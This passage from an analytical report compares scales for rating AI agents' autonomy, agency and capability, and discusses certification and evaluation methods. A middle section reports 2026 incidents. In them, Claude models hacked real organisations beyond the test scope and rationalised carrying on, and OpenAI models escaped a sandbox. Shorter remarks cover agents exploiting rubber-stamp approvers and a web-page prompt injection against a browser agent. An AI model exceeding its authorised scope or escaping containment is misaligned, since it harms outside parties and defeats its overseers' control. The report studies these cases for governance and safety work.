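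### How the levels match DeepMind's

Lassiter and Bent describe DeepMind's scale as centred on the agent's role and this scale as centred on the user's. The table pairs levels from the two scales by their definitions, but only some of the pairs match closely.

| User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Nearest AI role (DeepMind) | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| No equivalent | 0: No AI | The user-role scale begins once there is an agent |
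| 1: Operator | 1: Tool and 2: Consultant | The user is in charge in all three cases. DeepMind separates routine help from substantial help; the user-role scale doesn't |
| 2: Collaborator | 3: Collaborator | Closely: both sides plan and work |
| 3: Consultant | 4: Expert | Fairly closely: the AI leads and a person guides it. DeepMind also lets the person do parts of the task |
| 4: Approver | 5: Agent, in part | Both can work without continuous oversight and consult a person when necessary |
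| 5: Observer | 5: Agent, in part | Both are called fully autonomous, but an observer can't answer questions |

The word "consultant" needs particular care, because it names the AI in DeepMind's scheme and the user in the other. DeepMind's consultant is an AI that waits for a person to call on it. In the user-role scheme, the consultant is a person whom the AI calls on while it runs the project. A hospital that orders a "consultant-level" system might expect a program that its doctors can consult and receive one that consults its doctors. ("Collaborator" causes no such trouble, since if one side is a collaborator, so is the other.)

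The top levels of the two scales also differ. Morris and colleagues expect a fully autonomous AI to know when to consult humans, so a personal assistant that checks with its owner before an expensive purchase could be at their level 5. On the user-role scale it would be at level 4. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the user-role scale for public agencies and other regulated settings, and its level 5 allows the person monitoring the agent to intervene. Readers therefore can't tell from "level 5" alone whether people can advise the system, interrupt it or only switch it off.

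Another scale, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), grades systems by a person's role in approving their actions. Lassiter and Bent report that it has four steps: the system only recommends actions, acts once a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts with no human involvement. A level 4 research agent would move between these steps during a single job, because it needs approval to log in to a website but not to choose a dataset. A level 5 agent has an off switch, so it arguably belongs on the third step rather than the fourth.

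Like the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) uses the user-role levels, in its case to rate products.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body, such as a government agency, a non-profit organisation or a company, could certify an agent's level. An autonomy certificate would be a digital document stating the maximum level at which an agent can operate, given its technical specification (the model, prompts and tools) and the environment it works in.

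The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent, set up privately for testing, and an "autonomy case". This is a written argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. It is modeled on the safety case, in which a developer argues that a system is safe in a given setting. The issuer would then run its own private tests. If the agent behaved as the autonomy case described, the issuer would grant the certificate, and the developer would store it with the agent so that other developers and agents could read it. If not, the developer would have to revise the agent or the case. A later change to the specification or the environment could invalidate the certificate. The developer would then repeat the procedure, perhaps more quickly if the change was small.

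Feng and colleagues propose using autonomy certificates to direct safety testing. Testers could focus on long-term planning in agents certified for levels 4 and 5, and on how agents decide to seek feedback at levels 2 and 3. Certificates could also help engineers combine agents from different developers. A system of only level 1 agents would make no progress because each would be waiting for an operator, while level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could easily steer or audit the system. Feng and colleagues also want certificates to refine the pass-or-fail thresholds in companies' safety frameworks, since an agent that needs one simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs none.

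It is difficult to guarantee that an agent will go "no higher", because no number of successful tests can rule out a counterexample. An agent that asked before each of 500 payments might not ask before the next. A payment system that blocks payments without a person's approval is much better evidence than the agent's record of asking. Renewal could also be a burden, because prompts are part of the specification and developers may edit them every few days.

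### Assisted evaluation

The issuer would need some way to find an agent's level. Ordinary benchmarks usually measure whether an agent completes tasks alone, so they give little information about the user's part. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a human or AI user stands by to help and keeps a record of the help given. The procedure has four steps:

1. The tester chooses a set of tasks and a success threshold, for example 80%.
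2. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches the threshold on all the main tasks, it is at level 5.
3. If it falls short, it tries again with a user who does what an approver does, such as accepting or rejecting proposals. If that isn't enough, the user gives advice as a consultant would in the next round, and becomes more involved each time.
4. When the agent reaches the threshold, the tester examines the record of the user's help and assigns the matching level.

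An agent at level 1 would go through all five rounds, which could be expensive. A tester can save time by starting at the level the agent probably has, then giving less help if it succeeds and more if it fails.

This procedure measures an agent's autonomous capacity rather than its autonomy, which is what the scale defines. Feng and colleagues had set out to separate the two. They first write that an evaluation should measure how much involvement an agent *requests*, but the procedure finds the least involvement the agent *needs* to succeed.

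Suppose a developer requires an excellent model to get approval before every action. Under the definition, this agent has low autonomy, but the evaluation rates it too high, at level 4 or 5. In the first round, no user is there to approve anything. If the agent stops and waits, it fails that round but passes the next, where a user approves its proposals, so it is rated level 4. If the tester turns off the approval requirement so that the first round can go ahead, the agent succeeds alone and is rated level 5.

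The evaluation can also misjudge a weak agent that never asks for help, even though its user can step in. The agent fails when it works alone or with only the user's approvals or advice, and passes only when the user takes over the difficult parts, so the evaluation puts it at level 2. In ordinary use, however, the agent carries on without asking, and a busy user may not notice that it needs help. This mistake is the more dangerous one because a level 2 certificate suggests that the agent works closely with a person.

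The rating also depends on the tasks and the threshold. Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% could move an agent from level 5 to level 3 without changing the agent. Replacing the model with a better one could move it back up, even if the developer kept every approval rule. Capability, which the worked example held fixed, therefore again affects the autonomy level.

The phrase "maximum level at which an agent can operate" allows the certificate to be read as a licence, stating how much independence an agent can handle. Assisted evaluation would still be useful for a licence, because an agent that succeeds only with advice shouldn't be licensed to work without it. But the autonomy case is supposed to prove how the agent *will* behave, and evidence of what it can handle doesn't prove that. An issuer would need to know both the level an agent can handle and the level at which its developer has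 set it to run, and should worry most when the developer's setting is higher.

### Measuring requests instead of needs

Testers can make the user's help useless, so that the number of times an agent asks for help doesn't also reflect how much it needs help. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, using a simulated beer supply chain. Language-model agents ran a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer, each ordering stock and waiting weeks for it to arrive. The researchers wrote five prompts based on the user-role levels, ranging from telling the agent to let the user drive all decisions to telling it to operate fully independently. An agent could consult the simulated user about any task, but the user always approved and never added anything.

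Trumpler and colleagues then calculated an autonomy score from the record of tasks:

$$AS = w_1 \cdot IR + w_2 \cdot (1 - CR)$$

Here $IR$, the initiative rate, is the share of tasks that the agent created for itself, and $CR$, the consultation rate, is the share on which it consulted the user. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ add up to 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1. The score doesn't depend on whether the agent succeeds at its tasks.

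The researchers split 240 runs evenly across the five prompts, but the scores clustered near the top, with a mean of 0.83 and a range of 0.33 to 0.97. One possible explanation is that agents told to defer to the user often didn't. Another is that the initiative rate rises whenever an agent breaks its goals into many smaller tasks, which the researchers had encouraged by giving each agent three broad goals. If the two rates are weighted equally, an agent that created 90% of its tasks and consulted the user on half of them would score 0.70, which seems high for an agent that consults the user so often. The consultation rate alone is closer to what Feng and colleagues mean by autonomy, but it can't identify level 2, where the user does part of the work, because this simulated user only ever approves.

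In one experiment where help did matter, the number of times an agent asked for help was a very poor guide to how much help it needed. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system that lets people revise an agent's plan and assist it while it works. Its developers tested it on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, with a simulated user who could comment on plans and answer requests for help. When a more capable model played the user, the agent got 42.6% of the tasks right and asked for help during 4.3% of them, which means it failed about 93 tasks and asked for help on about 7. When the simulated user instead had extra information about the tasks, the agent asked for help during 10% of them. The number of requests therefore varied with who was available to help, so a tester who counts requests has to keep the user the same for every agent.

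Some requests also deserve more weight than others. The AI grader in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) marks an agent down when the user has to steer the work unnecessarily, but not when the agent asks about something it couldn't have known, such as a missing value. This seems sensible, since an agent should ask for a customer's account number rather than guess it. But the autonomy score also depends on whether the agent finished the job, so it again includes success.

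A more direct fix is to count the points at which the design forces an agent to stop. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which covers AI agents for chemistry, proposes dividing the number of mandatory human checks by the number of consequential decisions. If an agent makes 20 such decisions and must wait for a person at 5 of them, the rate is 0.25, regardless of how good its chemistry is. A separate rate records how often the agent completes its cycle of work. Reporting both rates would separate what the agent is allowed to do alone from how often it succeeds, which assisted evaluation doesn't do. Someone still has to decide which decisions are consequential, and a developer who wants a low autonomy rating has a reason to keep that list short.

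### Estimating autonomy from code

Mandatory checks are usually part of an agent's software, so an inspector may be able to find them without running the agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, a free framework for connecting language models to tools, users and each other. Three researchers read the code and rated each application's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two attributes concern what the agent can affect, and the other three concern oversight: whether the developer has fixed or limited the exchanges between agents, whether the agents consult a person, and whether anyone can see what the agents are doing.

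AutoGen's human input setting makes consultation fairly easy to rate. An agent set to "always" asks for a person's input after every step. One set to "terminate" consults the user only about when to finish, and one set to "never" doesn't wait for human input. Seven of the ten applications got the higher autonomy rating on this attribute, one the middle and two the lower.

The three raters agreed reasonably well, with an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.65 for human consultation but only 0.30 for the actions an agent can take, partly because developers can add tools that don't appear in AutoGen's own settings.

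Even the human-input setting can mislead an inspector, because an agent set to "always" may carry on after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply. Applications with several agents are even harder to rate. Cihon and colleagues write that two of them, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each have one agent that consults a person and others that do the work without consulting anyone. Under the rating rules, this mixture belongs in the middle, but Dream Team received the higher autonomy rating and GraphRAG the lower one. The ratings also don't reflect how much an agent does between consultations, so an agent that needs approval for every mouse click could get the same rating as one that needs it only after trying several searches.

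Whether code inspection or testing works better depends on what makes the agent stop. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, where the software always pauses at a fixed step, from an escalation, where the agent decides it needs a person. An inspector can find a checkpoint in the code, even at a step that a test might never reach. For an escalation, an inspector can see only that the agent has a way to contact someone, and a tester has to run the agent to learn how often it does.

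Safin and Balta describe a public-sector system that sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right department. In an early version, an expert approved every email. The system now refers a document to an expert only when its confidence falls below a set threshold. They rate it at level 5 for the documents it sends by itself and level 4 for the rest. An inspector could read the threshold in the code, but would have to run the system on real documents to learn whether experts see 1% or 40% of them, and whether the ones it sends by itself go to the right department.

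Code inspection would probably catch the weak agent that never asks for help, which assisted evaluation rated at level 2, because its human-input setting would be "never". Inspection also takes few resources and avoids the danger of running an agent whose behaviour is still unknown. But it requires access to the code and can't show whether a model obeys an instruction to consult its user. In the supply-chain experiment, the five levels existed only as such instructions. Running the agent can reveal disobedience, but only in the situations testers create.

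Neither method shows whether a real person's approval has any effect. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will lose interest and agree to everything, and that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit this to gain more autonomy. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if approval is a formality, the agent's actual autonomy is higher than its configuration indicates. The recommended evidence for a profile includes how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they notice incorrect proposals planted by testers, with the resulting actions blocked before they can do harm. An agent designed for level 4 is operating close to level 5 if its reviewer accepts every proposal within two seconds, including the planted ones.

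## What tools and surroundings add to capability and autonomy

An agent with access to a company's bank account can do more damage than one without it, even if both have the same capability and autonomy levels. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues account for this by separating autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent with few tools has little agency. In their example, an agent that can call a calculator but can't browse the web has low agency but high autonomy, because it runs constantly in the background of an application and does large numbers of calculations without user supervision. A second agent has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback, so it has more agency and less autonomy.

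A highly autonomous agent whose only tool is a calculator can be harmless, but that depends on where its results are used. A wrong total in a draft spreadsheet would do little harm, but the same error could kill a patient if a hospital pump used it to set a dose. Anyone assessing the risk needs to know how the agent's output will be used as well as which tools it has.

Safin and Balta define five levels of agency to use alongside the user-role levels of autonomy. At level 1, a model works only on material that someone supplies. Level 2 adds local tools with no outside access, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields, and level 3 lets the agent read outside sources. A level 4 agent can change outside records in ways that are easy to undo, for example by creating a note that a caseworker can amend. At level 5, the agent can make changes that are hard to undo, such as a payment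 or a final submission.

Two of Safin and Balta's example systems are at opposite corners of this scheme. A "supertool" can update official records or send formal notices, but a person triggers every step. An "autonomous monitor" continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, but it can't change official records. Safin and Balta consider both workable in regulated settings. They argue that agency and autonomy are coupled in practice. In their view, an agent that does more alone should have narrower powers, because people can correct fewer of its mistakes. This is advice about which combinations to choose, and it doesn't show that the two scales measure the same thing. A designer can lower one to compensate for the other only if the two can vary separately.

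### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind rate agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They adapted the autonomy levels from the SAE scale for driving automation. Goal complexity depends on how many steps and choices a goal involves, whether the agent has to balance several aims, and what it must avoid. In the table below, the "principal" is whoever directs the agent, usually a person but sometimes another AI system.

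| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No ability in any domain |
| 1 | Does one automated task; the rest happen under direct oversight | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of automated tasks; the principal must be ready to take control | One goal, with a more complex sequence of actions | Closely related tasks, such as board games |
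| 3 | Does most tasks independently; needs the principal's input on critical decisions | Splits a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the rest | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | Most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Also generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

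Efficacy is the agent's ability to perceive its environment and have a causal effect on it. An AI that executes trades worth millions of dollars has more efficacy than one that only recommends trades. The efficacy level combines two ratings, the agent's causal impact within its environment and the type of environment. Causal impact ranges from observation only, through constrained (small, local and temporary effects) and intermediate (substantial and lasting effects), to comprehensive (close to full control). A simulated environment has controlled boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output and act on it. In a physical environment, the agent acts on objects directly, and its actions may be irreversible.

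| Environment | Observation only | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Apart from the column for observation only, the matrix is simple addition. With the other three columns numbered $i = 1$ to $3$ and the rows numbered $j = 1$ to $3$, every entry in them follows from

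$$E = i + j - 1$$

One step up in impact therefore counts as much as one step towards the physical world. An agent with complete control of a simulation gets E.3, and so does one with a slight effect on physical objects, although the first can't hurt anyone if its simulation is sealed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the matrix as a rough guide whose weightings may need to change. They also say agents in fully contained environments may need only basic controls, which suggests that a sealed simulation should be rated lower than the matrix allows.

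A bigger problem is that the matrix has no row for direct action online. Software that trades shares or deletes a customer database affects the outside world without a human intermediary, so its environment isn't mediated, but it doesn't handle physical objects either. Much of the consequential work that companies now give to agents is of this kind.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring an agent's impact by its empowerment, a score from 0 to 1 for how much its actions can influence what it will later perceive. Scores above 0 but below 0.33 would count as constrained, and scores of 0.67 or more as comprehensive. This measure would miss any harm that the agent never observes, such as the trouble it causes a customer by closing the wrong account.

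They then use the four dimensions to draw up "agentic profiles" of four systems:

| Dimension | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

AlphaGo chooses its own moves but can only play Go. ChatGPT-3.5 answers on almost any subject, but a person has to start each task, check the result and act on it. When it has tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, can carry out long sequences of actions and operate other software. The Waymo car drives through real traffic and occasionally requests help from remote staff. It has the highest autonomy and efficacy of the four but is less general than either language model, so a single ranking would hide differences that matter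 to a regulator. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want autonomy to determine how closely people monitor an agent, efficacy to determine the safety requirements, and generality to determine whether rules for one industry are enough. Goal complexity indicates how hard it will be to check that the agent is doing what people want.

They also say that one model's profile can "vary hugely" with its tools and environment. The table doesn't show this, because ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are different models. Comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without tools would have shown how much of the difference comes from the tools.

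### Autonomy as a capacity

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, while Feng and colleagues define it by how developers design an agent to operate. A highly capable agent that needs approval for every action therefore rates high under the first definition and low under the second. Although both scales have levels 1 to 5, their numbers are not directly comparable.

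The level descriptions don't describe only capacity either. At A.2 the principal "must remain engaged", which could mean that the agent needs supervision or that its operators insist on it. AlphaGo gets A.3 partly because people start and end its games and make sure it follows tournament rules, although those arrangements have little to do with what the program can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also warn that A.5 is usually undesirable because it entails the loss of the principal's control. That warning makes sense for permitted or exercised autonomy but not for capacity, since a system that can do everything alone can still have a supervisor.

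The dimensions are harder to separate in a working system than in a hypothetical one. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses scenarios in which autonomy varies while efficacy, generality and goal complexity stay fixed. Developers rarely change one dimension alone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect better reasoning to raise both autonomy and goal complexity, and they note that access to outside information can make an agent better informed and also capable of more complex goals.

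### Four features of agentic systems

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree and name four features that increase it:

- **Underspecification** is how far a system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- **Directness of impact** is how far its actions affect the world without a human in between.
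- **Goal-directedness** is how far it acts as if its developers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning** is how far they designed or trained it to make decisions that build on one another towards a goal, or to predict events far ahead.

Someone who compiles a literature review with a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers and write up the results. A more agentic system would take the topic, then search for and choose the papers itself.

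Chan and colleagues think that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact but overlaps with the other features, so they prefer to rate the features separately. They give factory robots as an example of autonomy without agency. Many such robots work for long periods without an operator, but they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. This explanation relies on the robots' surroundings, which none of the four features covers. If the owner moved a robot into a public corridor without changing its program, it would score the same on all four features but be far more dangerous.

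The word "agency" is now nearly as ambiguous as "autonomy". Feng and colleagues treat it as depending largely on tools, while Chan and colleagues treat it as a combination of four features. The glossary in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines agency as the capacity to act purposefully and uses a separate term, "action space", for the tools, permissions and systems available to an agent. "Action space" is the clearer term for these because it can't be confused with an ability.

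Skill with tools is an ability and needs to be measured separately from access to tools. Lassiter and Bent include tool use under "environmental interaction", one of five dimensions in their survey, and describe a Tool Dexterity Index. An agent earns 1 point for using a tool optimally, loses 1 for misusing a tool and loses half a point for ignoring a better one. The tester then divides the total by the number of opportunities to use tools. Seven optimal uses, two misuses and one ignored better tool in ten opportunities give a score of 0.45. The calculator agent could score a perfect 1, even though it can affect almost nothing.

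### Capabilities and affordances

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, explain more precisely how access relates to ability. They work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. A system's affordances are the resources and opportunities it has for influencing the world, such as an internet connection. Its absolute capabilities are everything useful it could do given any affordances at all. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include whatever it could do after using its present affordances to get more. These sets fit inside one another:

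$$\text{contextual} \subseteq \text{reachable} \subseteq \text{absolute}$$

A chatbot saved on a disk but not loaded has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but not the contextual capability. GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers itself, but with web access it can find an online calculator, so the addition is a reachable capability. DeepMind's principle of rating potential is closest to absolute capability, whereas the damage a system could do on a particular day depends on its contextual or reachable capabilities.

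Sharkey and colleagues call absolute capabilities and affordances "orthogonal". A new internet connection adds to what a system can do now without changing what it could do in principle. Training on a fixed collection of text does roughly the reverse. They want more auditing as either increases, and they recommend that auditors review any proposal to expand a system's affordances, even if the model stays the same.

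Affordances and absolute capabilities are sometimes harder to separate than the word "orthogonal" suggests. Sharkey and colleagues count a system's standing instructions as part of the system itself. When a developer adds a tool, the upgrade usually includes both a connection to the tool, which is a new affordance, and instructions for using it, which change the system's absolute capabilities.

A second difficulty is how to classify approval rules, such as a rule that an agent must ask a human before spending money or running code. Sharkey and colleagues class such a rule as a limit on affordances, while Feng and colleagues would class it as lower autonomy. An assessor who used both frameworks could count one approval step twice and conclude that a system has two safeguards when it has one.

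Sharkey and colleagues also expect affordances and capabilities to become correlated in very capable systems. Such systems are more attractive to thieves, who would use them in ways the developer never approved, and the systems may be able to copy themselves elsewhere. A system that can interact with the world only through a terminal might persuade the researchers using it to give it internet access.

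### The 2026 cybersecurity-test incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional network. The model was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. The incidents covered seven runs, and in each run a single copy of a model actively worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours. The safeguards that normally block hacking were off, as is standard in such tests.

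The tests that Anthropic meant to run differed from the ones it ran in what the models could reach. Neither a capability level nor an autonomy level could capture this difference, because either way the models had the same abilities and worked for hours without a person approving their actions. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix, the intended tests belong in the simulated row, but the actual ones would need a row for direct action online, which the matrix lacks. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as planned.

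The incidents also show that a system's affordances can differ from what its operators think they are. One incident happened in January 2026, but neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests knew about the open connection until July. Any record of these systems' affordances that relied on the test design would have been wrong for half a year.

Access only partly explained the incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the instructions had misled the models. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

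The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer evidence that it wasn't, the model kept taking offensive actions until the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model of roughly equal capability stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real, but carried on in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

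These tests used different scenarios, so they aren't a fair comparison of the models. Anthropic later gave several models the same simulated exercise, which could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Since the tools and surroundings were the same, the gap probably reflects the models' propensities rather than their abilities. The rates may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

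In a separate case, the internet access was intentional. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions" (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026), with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The model also had internet access in the other 34 runs but took no such action, so access made the harm possible but didn't determine whether it happened.

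OpenAI's models, by contrast, obtained access for themselves. In July 2026 the company disclosed that the models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sharkey and colleagues predicted this kind of link between capability and affordances, which limits how far affordances can be treated as a fixed setting. A strong system may gain access beyond the connections its operator provided, so a list of those connections is a better guide to what a weak system can reach.

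### Which dimensions do independent work

An extra dimension is worth rating separately if two systems with the same capability and autonomy levels can differ on it in a way that changes what could go wrong. Affordances meet this test, as the configuration error showed. Efficacy meets it only in part, because one of its components, the type of environment, describes a system's surroundings, while the other, causal impact, depends on both access and skill. A trading agent might move a market because its account is large or because it trades well, and the two cases would call for different precautions.

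Goal complexity and generality add useful detail, but they mostly restate capability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call goal complexity a dimension of an agent's overall capability, and generality is half of DeepMind's capability rating. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of autonomy, taken literally, also describes an ability. On that reading, three of their four dimensions are about what an agent can do, and none is reserved for what its operators allow it to do.

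Of the features Chan and colleagues list, long-term planning is also largely an ability, and directness of impact is close to exercised autonomy. Underspecification adds more, because it depends partly on how people word a task. The instructions in Anthropic's tests set no limits on where a model could look for the hidden data. In July, Anthropic thought that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. Doing so would not have changed the models' abilities or how long they worked unsupervised. However, it might not have kept Mythos 5 within scope, given how often that model went outside the permitted scope in the later simulation.

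Propensities meet the test too, but they are the hardest to measure. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a tester can prove a dangerous capability exists by eliciting it once, whereas measuring a propensity requires a representative sample of the situations a system might face. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe in Mythos 5. Those checks had never included a hacking exercise that had no solution within its scope and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

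## Whether capability decides how much autonomy systems are given

Even if capability and autonomy are separate measures, they could rise together, as height and weight do in children. Three claims about how capability affects autonomy are easy to confuse, and each needs different evidence.

The *unlocking claim* is that a form of autonomy works well only once systems reach a certain level of capability. A weak system that did well on its own would count against it. The *cap claim* is that people give a system no more autonomy than it can handle. This would be false if many systems had more autonomy than they could handle. The *push claim* is that people give systems more autonomy because the systems have become more capable. It would be weakened if autonomy stayed level while models improved, or rose when they hadn't.

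Morris and colleagues make the unlocking claim and describe their two scales as correlated. Any of the three claims could explain a correlation, but one could also arise because models, tools and interfaces all improve from year to year.

### Assistants that were "not yet unlocked"

DeepMind's table marks autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked" and ties them to Exceptional AGI (at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults) or superintelligence. By the end of 2025, companies were already selling assistants that filled in forms, placed orders and made bookings, using models that few people would have rated at either level.

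*The 2025 AI Agent Index* describes 30 such products as of 31 December 2025 and rates them on the user-role scale. It places the twelve chat products mostly at levels 1 to 3 and the five browser agents, which click and type on websites, at levels 4 to 5. The other thirteen are platforms for automating office work. It rates these at levels 1 to 2 while staff are designing an agent and at levels 3 to 5 once the agent is running, often because an event such as a new email starts the agent without anyone present.

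Seven researchers assigned the ratings from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and sometimes opened an account to look at the interface. They didn't test how the agents behaved. A second researcher checked each entry, and developers had four weeks to send corrections, although only four of the 30 replied substantively. Where customers could build their own agents, the researchers rated the most capable one a customer could readily configure. The ratings therefore describe how much autonomy a product permits, often near its upper limit.

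The researchers also left out products that couldn't reach level 2, so the sample can show that highly autonomous products exist but not how common they are. Ratings for a single date can't establish the AI Agent Index website's claim that autonomy levels are rising, even though 24 of the 30 products launched or gained major agent features in 2024 and 2025.

The DeepMind prediction may still hold despite the high autonomy rating of Comet, Perplexity's browser. The researchers put Comet at levels 4 to 5 because it carries out a task without further user involvement. But a developer can reach level 5 on the user-role scale just by leaving out any way for the user to take part. Nothing in the index shows that Comet meets DeepMind's extra conditions for level 5, which are acting in an aligned way and knowing when to consult someone.

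The unlocking claim is also about success, and Comet's record is mixed. Security researchers found that malicious text on a web page could make Comet carry out an attacker's commands, and Amazon threatened legal action because Comet didn't identify itself as an agent. DeepMind's table also allows for such products, since it lists what would make full autonomy *likely* to succeed but not what would make it *possible*.

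The unlocking claim has not been disproved, partly because it is hard to test. A defender could explain an autonomous assistant's failure by saying that its level of autonomy wasn't yet unlocked, and could dismiss its success at a few errands by saying that it isn't really fully autonomous. A fair test would define success in advance, for example as the share of customers who still let the assistant shop unattended after six months. It would also need a capability rating that nobody can yet calculate.

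### One model at several levels

The index is much better evidence against the stronger claim that capability *determines* autonomy. Nearly all 30 products use models from three families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), yet their autonomy ratings cover the whole scale.

| Product | User-role level | Models | What changes the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1–2 | GPT-5.1, two versions of GPT-5, GPT-4o | Little: it returns to the user after each request |
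| ChatGPT Agent | 2–4 | The same list | User and agent could hand control to each other; the agent sometimes went ahead if the user didn't answer |
| Codex | 1–3 | GPT-5 by default | Whether the user has marked a folder as trusted |
| Claude Code | 1–4 | Any Claude model | Planning mode or automatic approval |
| HubSpot Breeze | 1–3 in design, 5 in use | OpenAI models | Whether events can start the agent |

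The table's most obvious comparison, between ChatGPT and ChatGPT Agent, is also the least reliable, because the two products may have differed in capability. The AI Agent Index lists the same models for both, which suggests that OpenAI sold the same models at two levels of autonomy. However, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the agent at its launch as a new model in the same family as o3, an earlier reasoning model. The products also had different tools, since the agent could take actions in a browser and a terminal.

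Settings within a single product make a cleaner comparison. According to the AI Agent Index's *Codex* entry, OpenAI's coding agent starts by asking for approval before every edit or command. Once the user marks a folder as trusted, the agent, still running the same model, edits files there freely and interrupts only when it needs to work outside that folder or its protected environment. Claude Code covers an even wider range, from something close to a plain chatbot to an agent that plans and takes many steps without approval.

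Capability may still matter. All these products use leading models, and GPT-5 and the Claude models may already have passed any minimum ability that an unattended coding agent needs. To find that minimum, someone would have to put a much weaker model into Codex and see at which autonomy setting people stopped using it.

The index offers less support for the cap claim. If developers limited autonomy to what their agents could handle, they would presumably test the agents and be able to stop them. Of the 13 products that the index places at "frontier levels of autonomy", only four have published any safety evaluation of the agent itself rather than the model inside it. Four of the 30 products act autonomously but have no documented way for a user to stop them. Developers may have run tests and built controls without describing them publicly, so this shows only that outsiders have little reason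 to assume a cap.

### How much autonomy people use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses millions of interactions with agents in late 2025 and early 2026. Half the evidence comes from Claude Code, where the researchers could follow a session from start to finish, though nearly all the work is programming. The rest comes from Anthropic's public interface for developers, which thousands of companies use to build their own agents. It covers a much wider variety of work, but the researchers could see only separate tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) and couldn't join them into sessions. To protect privacy, Claude classified the material and no person read it.

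| Measure | Newer users or simplest tasks | Experienced users or complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions in which the user approved every action automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupted | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |
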